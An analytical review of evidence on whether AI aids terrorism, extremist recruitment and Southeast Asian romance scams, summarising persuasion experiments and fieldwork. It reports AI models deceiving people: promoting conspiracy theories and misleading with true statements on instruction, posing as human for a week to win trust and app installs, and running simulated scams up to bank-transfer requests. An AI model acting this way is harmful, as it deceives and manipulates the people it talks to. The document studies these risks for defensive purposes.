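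Hughes and colleagues studied the online underground, not organised crime groups, and AI coding tools have improved a lot since their paper appeared in early 2026. Their findings still fit the idea that AI spread first among criminals who were already sending messages in bulk.

Wells expected AI to feature in more terrorism prosecutions as it becomes an ordinary way to look things up. Terrorists had been slow to adopt cryptocurrency partly because everyone else was, but some AI companies already had hundreds of millions of users by 2025. He warned that the increase might only mean that terrorists use the same software as everyone else.

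### Turning the criteria against the sceptics

Someone could accept nearly all of the sceptics' premises and come to the opposite conclusion. If terrorists like tools that are cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, an open-weight model without safeguards should suit them very well. No company can monitor it or take it away when it runs on a private computer. On this view, the parking timer is a reason to worry, because it shows how readily a violent group will adopt an ordinary product that works.

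Broekaert and Clarke found a user of Islamic State's chat server recommending AI models that run on a personal computer, because "you can ask it anything without worrying" that a company will report you. Such models are often much weaker than the best commercial ones, but they may be good enough for many tasks.

This reply has two problems. The largest open-weight models need far more computing power than an ordinary home computer has, so a group must either use a weaker model or give up some privacy by using somebody else's server. More importantly, most of the advantages concern availability, which makes terrorists more likely to adopt the tool, but a tool can be cheap, private and easy to use and still add little to what a group achieves.

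Small gains accumulate over a long exchange with a model. It might correct one misunderstanding after another, or make a lonely person feel that someone is taking their plan seriously. Sceptics often object that dangerous information is already on the internet, but they assume that a single decisive secret is what matters.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a plan has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success. The whole plan works about 11% of the time. If advice raises each step to 90%, the plan works about 35% of the time, although no single piece of advice was decisive. But suppose one step succeeds only 5% of the time and advice cannot improve it. Improving the other nine still almost triples the plan's chance of success, but only from 0.7% to 1.9%. Small gains compound, but a hard step that advice cannot improve can keep the added harm small.

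The calculation also assumes that all the advice helps. But a model can be wrong, and one that still has its safeguards may discourage the user or suggest that they talk to someone. Many small effects add up to a large one only if most of them are in the same direction.

This reply mostly concerns people who radicalise by themselves, while the sceptics' history is largely about what organisations choose to adopt, so both could be right.

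### Modest gains on both sides

CSIS takes a position between the two. It gives practical reasons why terrorists are cautious about new technology. A new type of bomb that fails to explode wastes scarce resources and embarrasses the group, and repeated testing exposes members to surveillance. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Even the September 11 attacks combined two old methods, hijacking and suicide terrorism. But CSIS also expects terrorists to take up whatever becomes common in everyday software, and it notes that younger members drove much of Islamic State's success on social media.

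CSIS forecasts only modest gains for less skilled attackers, partly because attacks are hard to carry out. A model can organise information and suggest ways round a problem, but untrained attackers often fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics. CSIS gives no figure for "modest", so the forecast is an expert judgement that would be hard to disprove. CSIS adds that small improvements matter more when a capable group is already carrying out many attacks.

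CSIS is more worried about groups and individuals who want mass death for its own sake. Most terrorist movements have supporters they would rather not kill, which is one reason few have shown much interest in biological weapons. Cults like Aum and people who hate society as a whole have no such reason to hold back. The IRA's preference for cheap, dependable tools may be a poor guide to how a doomsday cult would use a language model.

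CSIS expects AI to improve counterterrorism, which would continue a long contest in which violent groups and security agencies adapt to each other. When the IRA planted bombs, the British developed ways to inspect and disarm them remotely. Security agencies can now use AI to transcribe and translate phone calls, connect scattered records and find recruitment posts.

Terrorists are rare, which limits these gains. Suppose a system screens ten million people, 100 of whom are planning attacks, and that it detects 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, far too many for the police to investigate. AI probably helps more when investigators already have a suspect and more material than they can read.

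### How far the analogy goes

The record of earlier technologies is a reasonable basis for a first guess. Someone who knew only the last fifty years of terrorism would expect the next attack to involve a gun, a bomb, a knife or a vehicle, and would usually be right. The same record is much harder to use for estimating how much harm a new tool will add.

Whether AI looks like a real threat or a false alarm depends on whether it is compared with drones or with cyberweapons. Islamic State built a drone programme without a state sponsor, and used it to drop explosives, observe the battlefield and film propaganda. Both comparisons are fair, and neither checklist is precise enough to show which technology AI resembles more.

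A slow start is also hard to interpret. Broekaert and Clarke describe adoption in four phases: flawed experiments, gradual refinement, a breakthrough, and then a contest with the authorities. The clumsy AI bulletins of 2024 could be the first phase of something important or a fad that led nowhere. One weakness of the four-phase account is that its supporters can treat almost any failure as a step towards later success.

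Unlike most of the earlier tools, language models can answer follow-up questions, such as why a device failed. The IRA could not get that kind of help from a timer, nor can a reader get it from a manual. Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. A model might have preserved some of what they knew, though not the skill that came from practice. Experiments and fieldwork are needed to find out how much that would help, since the parking timer case offers no evidence on it.

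Fieldwork has already cast doubt on the claim of slow adoption. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Antonia Juelich, who interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria, found both main factions using AI faster and more systematically than earlier analysis had suggested. Boko Haram is a jihadist movement in a poor region, so neither religious scruples nor limited resources seem to have held it back much. Juelich's findings fit better with the sceptics' expectations about weapons. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes her judgement that the group's use of AI "remains conventional".

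## Experiments comparing AI with human persuaders

A chatbot could replace a group's few persuasive speakers only if it persuaded about as well as they do. Researchers have tested how well models persuade people on politics, charity and conspiracy theories, but they did not try to persuade anyone to join a violent movement.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with several kinds of human persuader. The researchers, mostly from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments involved 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 paid members of an online research panel.

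In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a proposed UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Software paired them at random with a person or an AI model and did not tell them which. Half the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The effect size is how many points higher average agreement was at the end than in the control group, so an effect of 10 points does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

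AI raised agreement by about 13 points. The human persuaders did less well, although most of them had good pay and time to prepare:

| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 laypeople picked by tournament | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | Four days' notice, three hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
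| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | Choice of issues, eight hours' paid research, some practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | Seven days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament had four rounds and 1,154 entrants. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did compared with AI.

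AI was more persuasive than people on all ten policies. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as AI's average, so the human averages are unlikely to mask a few brilliant persuaders. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to help the debaters catch up with the AI. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be due to chance. The AI's effect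 was still 4.1 points larger.

### Why the lead disappeared at human speed

The AI models wrote an average of 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. To test how much length and speed mattered, the researchers limited some of the AI persuaders to about 55 words per message and delayed each message by about 92 seconds. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about 1.7 points. The restricted AI exchanged as many messages per conversation as the ordinary AI, so the number of messages cannot explain the result.

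The researchers think the number of factual claims is the main reason. They used software to count checkable statements and found about 37 per conversation for the ordinary AI and 12 for the slowed one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. Participants rated the slowed AI lower mainly on the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned from it. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell about half as much.

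This is good evidence that AI's lead came from the volume of what it wrote, but weaker evidence that factual claims were the cause. Slowing the AI changed how fast it wrote, how much it wrote and how many claims it made, all at once, and the correlation rests on 13 averages. Even if claims do matter, the data cannot show why. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people might be impressed by a long list. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found mixed effects from instructing models to argue with information, which made one company's model more persuasive and another's much less persuasive.

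Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants who suspected their partner of lying were hardly more likely to have received false claims. A group with a false message would therefore be at little disadvantage in such a conversation, at least until someone else corrected the message.

AI's advantage may also be limited to typed conversation. At a normal speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a recruiter talking to someone in person can say as much in two minutes as the AI put into one message. The experiment's rules also slowed the human persuaders, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A group that wanted to pass its chatbot off as a person would have to slow it down and lose some of the advantage, since participants found the slowed AI more human than the fast one.

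Even at human speed, the AI did as well as debaters who had years of experience and hours of coaching. For estimating added harm, this tie matters about as much as the AI's lead, because a group short of persuasive speakers could gain a lot from a model that was only as good as those debaters.

### Donations, petitions and what remained months later

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants received a £1 bonus, talked to a canvasser or an AI, and could then donate any part of the bonus to the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p (6.6% of the bonus) and AI raised it by about 21p (21.3%). AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also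 gave more.

A few pence is a small sacrifice, but the result shows that AI's advantage extends beyond questionnaire answers. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found a similar effect on petition signing, though they did not compare AI with human persuaders. They asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs, with their own names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

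In September 2026 the team that had tested the debaters and canvassers contacted its participants again. Of those who had discussed policies, 2,782 answered the same questions five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another pound about four and a half months later, and neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

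AI therefore kept a slightly larger share of its effect than human persuaders did, but the effect was much smaller by then. The follow-up was not part of the original plan, but it is the best evidence on how long such persuasion lasts, and it suggests that one conversation has only a small lasting effect. A movement would probably send another message the next day, which a model makes almost free. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

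### An average difference close to zero

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies, had come to a very different conclusion six months before the debater experiments appeared. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies, with 17,422 participants in all. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly:

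g = (average effect of AI − average effect of humans) ÷ standard deviation

The pooled result was g = 0.02, a difference of one-fiftieth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The margin of error ran from slightly in favour of humans to slightly in favour of AI. Results also varied a great deal from study to study. About three-quarters of that variation reflected real differences between the studies and the rest was due to chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case.

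The two findings are compatible because they mostly concern different conditions. Seven of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis used a single written message, such as a short article in favour of vaccination. A person writing one message can take as long as they like, and the reader sees a few hundred words at most, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Under those conditions AI cannot benefit from writing more and faster, just as the slowed AI could not. The meta-analysis also covered older models. Its search for studies ended in May 2025, and several of the studies had used GPT-3, which came out in 2020.

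Experiments with the same model in both formats support this explanation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single message, and the later GPT-4.5 was 52% more so. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) explains in the same way why newer studies find AI more persuasive than humans.

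The meta-analysis itself is less clear. Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared the two formats directly. When they also adjusted for the model and the subject, conversation came out far ahead, but GPT-3 also came out far ahead of GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They warn that 12 results are too few for so many adjustments. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the later experiments.

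AI-written leaflets or posts are therefore likely to be about as persuasive as those a competent member of the group would write, but cheaper to produce. The evidence that AI persuades better than people comes from experiments in which it held conversations.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The policies in these experiments had reasonable arguments on both sides, but cults and extremist movements often need people to believe falsehoods. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is less persuasive when it argues for something false. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

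The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed almost all safeguards. It raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the two could easily be chance, so the truth had no clear advantage on average. But large shifts towards the truth were more common. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

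Removing the safeguards was hardly necessary. In the second experiment, the ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, promoted the theories in 97% of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points.

Costello and colleagues then told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, and left its ability to argue against them almost unchanged. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it as it laid out the facts. In the rest, it still had nearly two-thirds of its usual effect because it used true statements to mislead, a technique called paltering. Fact-checkers would struggle with this because each statement is correct.

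After each conversation in favour of a theory, a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to below its original level. This is encouraging, but the correction came within minutes, from researchers the participants had no reason to distrust. A recruiter would not arrange a correction, and might well warn people in advance not to believe one.

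The fourth experiment used four newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro promoted the theories when told to, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused and usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. So a developer can build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but the protection is limited as long as a group can switch to another company's model or an open-weight one.

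Believing a theory more strongly did not make people much keener to spread it. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Even with Claude and Grok, the proportion willing to post in favour of the theory rose by less than nine percentage points, which could be due to chance. After participants heard the case against the theory, the proportion fell by about 24 points. Religious and violent groups rely on new members to bring in friends and relatives, so changing someone's mind helps them less than it might seem if that person doesn't spread the belief. However, the experiment measured only intentions, because the researchers did not want to put more conspiracy theories online.

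AI can also help counter conspiracy theories. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in the days after two shootings, the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They recruited 472 people who held conspiratorial views about the first shooting and 1,042 who held them about the second. Some spent about seven minutes with a model that tried to change their minds. Others read a list of known facts or debated with a model whether cats or dogs make better companions.

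The persuasive conversation lowered belief by about 7 points more than the one about pets, and by about 6 points more than the list of facts. This is surprising because the model had little evidence to argue with at that stage. After the attack on Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on facts than it did with old conspiracy theories. It asked more questions and more often advised people to wait for reliable sources. In 34 conversations, it wrongly said that Kirk had not been murdered.

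Two months after the first shooting, people who had had the persuasive conversation were less inclined to see a cover-up in a second attempt on Trump's life. The Kirk experiment found no such benefit when the researchers asked about a later attack on a church. The conversation in that experiment also did not change support for political violence, which was about 12 on a 100-point scale with or without it. Nobody has shown that correcting beliefs helps against violence, but this result does not show that it is useless, because support was already so low that it had little room to fall.

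Any estimate of the harm AI adds should count this kind of correction as a help to defenders, but its value depends on whether believers will sit through it. In the Trump experiment, although participants were being paid to stay, 32 left the persuasive conversation. Three left the conversation about pets, which had roughly half as many participants.

### From agreement to joining

None of these experiments measured whether anyone joined a group. Paid volunteers chatted with a stranger for a few minutes and were then asked to fill in a rating scale, sign a petition or give away part of a pound. Converts to the Unification Church usually spent a long time among members before they committed, and about nine in ten guests at its workshops never joined. Several things could keep a person whose answers shifted on a scale from becoming a recruit.

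The most obvious difference between these experiments and ordinary life is that an experiment guarantees the conversation takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without that guarantee by giving 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

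The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts were one and 21 percentage points respectively. During the eight weeks, the chatbot argued its position in only about 3% of conversations, as a brief aside in a discussion of something else, and 40% of users never saw the argument. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as others, but their opinions moved no further.

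This is strong evidence that a chatbot could not quietly convert large numbers of people during ordinary use. It is less reassuring about people who contact a movement out of curiosity, because they have already agreed to talk. The open conversation is the better comparison for them. Tadepalli argues that persuasion on the scale seen in laboratories has not appeared outside them, and the difficulty of getting people to listen is probably a large part of the reason.

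Changing someone's mind and getting them to act also seem to be different skills. In the petition experiments, the approaches that changed opinions most were not those that produced the most signatures. An approach based on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting people to sign. The researchers compared only 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other, too few to rule out a modest link between persuasion and action. Still, making a large number of claims, which gave AI its lead over the debaters, may help less when a group wants its listeners to do something.

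More worryingly, the same experiments found that AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. Violent movements have many more sympathisers than members, as Kurzman's work on missing recruits showed, so a tool that turns agreement into action would address their main shortage, which is members. One approach took people through a series of increasingly specific promises and raised signing by 20.6 points. This resembles the way a religious group moves a visitor from a dinner to a weekend and then to a longer stay. But signing a petition takes a minute and requires no sacrifice, so it would be rash to assume that the method still works when the next step is to leave home or risk prison.

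These experiments also leave out friendship, which often came before belief in the studies of conversion. Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI only against strangers, and caution that it may not outdo someone the listener already knows and trusts. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) includes building relationships, holding attention and deceiving people in its definition of persuasion, and experiments on one short argument capture only part of that. They could overestimate AI's persuasiveness if people need a friend who can visit in person, or underestimate it if some people come to treat a chatbot as a friend.

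The results may also not hold for a teenager in north-east Nigeria, or for the small number of Britons who are close to joining an extremist group, because most participants were British or American adults who had signed up for online research. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, found that a model's influence differed significantly between countries and between subjects such as health and finance.

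That small number also makes changes in recruitment hard to detect. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would join a group after a conversation with a human recruiter, and that AI doubles this to two in 10,000. An experiment with 6,923 people would probably contain one recruit or none either way. To detect the doubling reliably, researchers would need more than 200,000 people on each side of the comparison. The existing studies could therefore miss a large change in recruitment, even though they can show that AI shifts average opinion.

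The experiments give some reason to expect AI to help recruiters, especially with people who are already sympathetic and willing to chat. They do not show how many more people would join. AI's lead of 4.6 points over debaters does not mean 4.6% more recruits, and AI could bring in no extra recruits at all if the group lacks friendship or a place to meet.

### What a closer experiment would measure

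A better test would start with people who have shown some interest in a group, and would assign them at random to a human recruiter, an AI recruiter, a human recruiter with AI help, or no recruiter. The last group is needed because some people join without any persuasion. The study would run for months and measure commitment by meetings attended, hours given each week, participants' own money spent, and contact lost with friends outside the group. It would then check who was still a member a year later. If 10% joined with a human recruiter and 15% with AI, about 700 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

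In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while the researchers varied how strongly it tried to form a relationship with them. About 89% stayed to the end, so repeated contact is practical to study. A trial related to romance scams measured trust after a week of chat. Neither study asked people to join a group.

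Researchers cannot ethically run the most informative experiment, which would try to draw people into a violent movement and leave them in it if the attempt succeeded. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in an experiment on people is indefensible, so they used milder outcomes as a stand-in for serious ones. Costello and colleagues rightly corrected the false beliefs they had created as soon as each conversation ended. Their experiments therefore cannot show how long belief in a conspiracy theory lasts when nobody corrects it, as is usual outside a laboratory.

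One way to avoid this problem is to study chatbots instead of people. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which one chatbot tried to influence another. The researchers asked the target how much money and how many hours a week it would give to the cause, and how willing it was to support violent protest and to go to war. Persuasion raised all four. These are sensible things to measure, but the answers are very weak evidence of what a person would do, because a chatbot has no savings, family or body to put at risk.

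A lawful group would be a better substitute. A hiking club, a charity that needs regular volunteers or a political party could let researchers assign consenting enquirers to human or AI recruiters and record who turns up and who stays. That would measure commitment over months without endangering anyone. It would not test whether an AI recruiter could overcome secrecy, the disapproval of family and the fear of arrest, which probably keep many sympathisers out of violent groups.

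## Organised romance scams before and after language models

A romance scammer seeking money works much like a recruiter for a cause. Both have to find a stranger, win their trust over weeks of conversation and then ask them to give up something valuable. Crime syndicates in Southeast Asia had built an industry of romance scams, largely with forced labour, before capable chatbots existed.

The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ, 2025) told the story of a worker it called Jaclyn, a former security guard who accepted an office job in Thailand. Traffickers instead took her to a compound in Myanmar, where her captors made her start online romances with strangers and steer them towards a fake investment platform. Her team of ten had to bring in ₱20 million (about $340,000) a month. When they missed the target, they had to run laps in the midday sun, and she was sometimes beaten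 with a pipe. She got out after two years.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) divides these scams into three stages, called hook, line and sinker. In the hook stage, workers use bought identities to open dating and social media accounts and send huge numbers of first messages, often pretending to have texted a wrong number. They ask those who reply about their job, family, daily routine and investments, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to respond.

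The line stage is weeks or months of friendly or romantic conversation. Workers follow playbooks and often paste in scripted lines. One survivor had posed as a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask many questions about that industry.

In the sinker stage, a senior operator takes over and persuades the victim to invest through a fake trading platform. The victim sees large profits on the screen and can usually withdraw a little money at first. The operator then presses for bigger sums and blocks withdrawals by inventing fees and technical faults until the victim gives up or has nothing left. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

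Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Some are converted casinos and others are purpose-built, with offices and dormitories. Several scam companies may share one compound, each with its own human resources department. Managers keep workers in debt by overcharging them, and charged one worker for "breathing seaside air". A reporter for OPB's *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border* (2026) visited the O'Smach compound on the Thai-Cambodian border, a site of about 197 acres where 10,000 people had worked.

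Estimates of the total workforce are rough. In August 2023 the United Nations cited estimates of at least 120,000 people trapped in scam operations in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia, according to ThePrint's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online scam centres across Southeast Asia*. By February 2026 the UN human rights office was estimating at least 300,000 forced workers from 66 countries, according to JURIST's *UN calls human trafficking for cyber-scam operations a ‘wicked problem’*. The later figure covers more countries, so the difference between the two is a poor measure of growth.

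Estimated losses have risen faster. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2024) put them at $18 billion to $37 billion for East and Southeast Asia in 2023. Fortune's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026) gives the UN estimate for 2025 as $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion. Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that the new figure includes Australia and New Zealand, and that the UN thinks losses at least tripled in two years. These totals cover many kinds of online scams, not only romance scams.

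### What insiders said about AI

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Most of the insiders were low-level scammers who had survived trafficking, but 30 were more senior, including compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

The best-known figure from these interviews is that 87% of scam labour consists of scripted conversation that a model could take over. It comes from one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. The researchers mapped the division using floor plans sketched by survivors and staffing figures confirmed by HR employees. About 260 of the staff worked on the first two stages. The other 40 or so ran the business, handled the final stage, laundered the money and looked after the technology. Other divisions may divide their staff differently, although insiders elsewhere described much the same handover from junior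 to senior staff.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they had used ChatGPT in their daily work. Managers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. Workers asked ChatGPT to rewrite rough drafts in a particular style, such as that of an upper-class professional, and to draft replies to victims' messages. They also used it to translate into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian. For short video calls, they used face-swapping software.

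This is good evidence that AI use was common in compounds, but it may not have been universal, because the researchers found their interviewees through charities and personal contacts. The insiders described AI mainly as an aid to workers. Fewer than 35% reported more ambitious trials, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once, and nobody described a model running the whole trust-building stage. The main reason they gave was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying an AI company for each message.

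### A week of texting with a person and an AI

In early 2025 Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could build trust without a human operator. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent, built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that the volunteers took for human. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

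To make the AI seem human, the researchers' software split its replies into short bursts, added typing errors, delayed answers by a few minutes and went offline at night. It also restarted conversations that had gone quiet. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scam playbooks. On the fourth day the AI's character was off sick, to arouse sympathy, and on the fifth was helping a friend improve a productivity app.

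On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI asked for help trying out a productivity app, while the human recommended a puzzle game, because two identical requests might have looked suspicious. 46% of the volunteers did as the AI asked, compared with 18% for the human partners. Volunteers also trusted the AI more, rating it 3.78 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.31 for the humans, according to Greenberg's WIRED article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026).

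Those percentages represent ten and four of the 22 volunteers. Ten out of 22 is compatible with a true rate from about a quarter to two-thirds. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no test result. The standard test for paired answers depends on how many of the four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's. If all four did, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold. Any less overlap would miss the threshold, with a figure of 7% if three did and 18% if none did. Some people may also have been more willing to help with a friend's project than to play a puzzle game, whoever asked.

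The trust ratings are stronger evidence, because every volunteer rated both partners on the same questions. If people trusted the two equally, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one trial in a hundred. The gap was clearest for emotional trust and the sense of connection. The AI's lead on reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise, could have been due to chance.

The skill of the human partners matters as much as the size of the sample. Greenberg reports that the researchers described the human scammer as an expert in romance scams, but their paper describes university staff who had six hours of training and did the texting as part of their ordinary jobs. They did not have months of practice or a supervisor who might beat them. Real scam workers would probably have done better, which would have reduced the AI's lead.

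On the other hand, a real worker handles dozens of victims and cannot give any of them much attention. Attention seems to have been the AI's main advantage. Volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive". In the large persuasion experiments, AI lost its lead over debaters when researchers made it write briefly and slowly. This AI also wrote short messages with pauses but still won more trust, perhaps because it was always attentive and available.

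The 46% is not an estimate of how many people would put money into a fake platform. Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so an app they recommended would have seemed fairly safe. The volunteers had also agreed to talk every day, whereas most people who receive a scammer's first message never reply.

The trial gives stronger evidence that an AI can pass as human for a week. Greenberg reports that only one volunteer worked out unaided that one partner was an AI. When the AI forgot a name or introduced itself twice, volunteers accepted its apology for being forgetful. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one, which Gressel and colleagues put down to hindsight. A model that did roughly as well as a syndicate's workers could change the business if it cost less.

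### Fewer captives, more victims, or both

The effect of automation on the total harm would depend on how a syndicate used it. The Myanmar division has about 260 people doing the chatting. As an invented example, suppose each brings one victim a month to the point of investing, and the senior operators have time for 400 a month.

| What the syndicate does | Victims defrauded per month | People doing the chatting |
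|---|---|---|
| Uses no AI | 260 | 260 |
| Replaces the chatters and keeps its output the same | 260 | 0 |
| Keeps the chatters and triples their output | 400 | 260 |
| Replaces the chatters and expands | 400 | 0 |

Tripling the chatters' output would bring 780 victims a month to the last stage, but the senior operators could deal with only 400, so AI would add 140 victims and free no workers. If the syndicate instead replaced its chatters, AI would add no victims, and 260 people would no longer be doing the work. A profitable business that found AI cheaper than its workers would probably both replace chatters and take on more victims.

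Combining these results into one figure would be a mistake. Victims lose savings and often suffer lasting distress. The UN report described in UN Geneva's *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (2026) found that workers in heavily guarded compounds suffered torture, sexual abuse and forced labour. There is no obvious way to weigh the harm to victims against the harm to workers, and a change that adds to one could reduce the other.

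Replacing workers with language models might also help current captives less than the table suggests. Compounds sometimes demand a ransom before they release a worker, so a syndicate that no longer needed its workers might try to ransom them rather than simply let them go. The clearer benefit would be that traffickers would have less reason to abduct more people.

Ransoms also help explain why syndicates have been slow to automate. "It's not only free labor, they also get money for those people as well," Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told Greenberg. The labour isn't quite free, though, because syndicates have to house, feed and guard their workers and keep the local authorities cooperative.

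In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) tested 19 models in ten simulated romance scams each, on mock dating, social media and email sites. In 21 of the 190 runs, the model got as far as emailing a request for a bank transfer (EconoTimes, *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests*, 2026). All 21 runs used open-weight models and cost about $0.20 each on average. The researchers estimate that capable open-weight models could cut the cost of a scam by more than 90%.

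That estimate is for a much easier job than a real scam. The researchers had programmed the targets to cooperate, and $0.20 doesn't cover months of conversation with someone who hesitates, or the accounts that platforms shut down. Still, the estimate weakens the insiders' argument about cost, which was about commercial prices in 2024 and 2025.

Gressel and colleagues also expect police raids on compounds to hasten automation by making coerced labour less practical. Erin West, a former Californian prosecutor who runs an anti-scam organisation, told Greenberg that compounds are the authorities' "big window" into the business, and that automated scammers could work from a two-bedroom apartment. Automation would mean fewer people were held captive, but police might be less likely to catch the scammers.

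### What would still limit the syndicates

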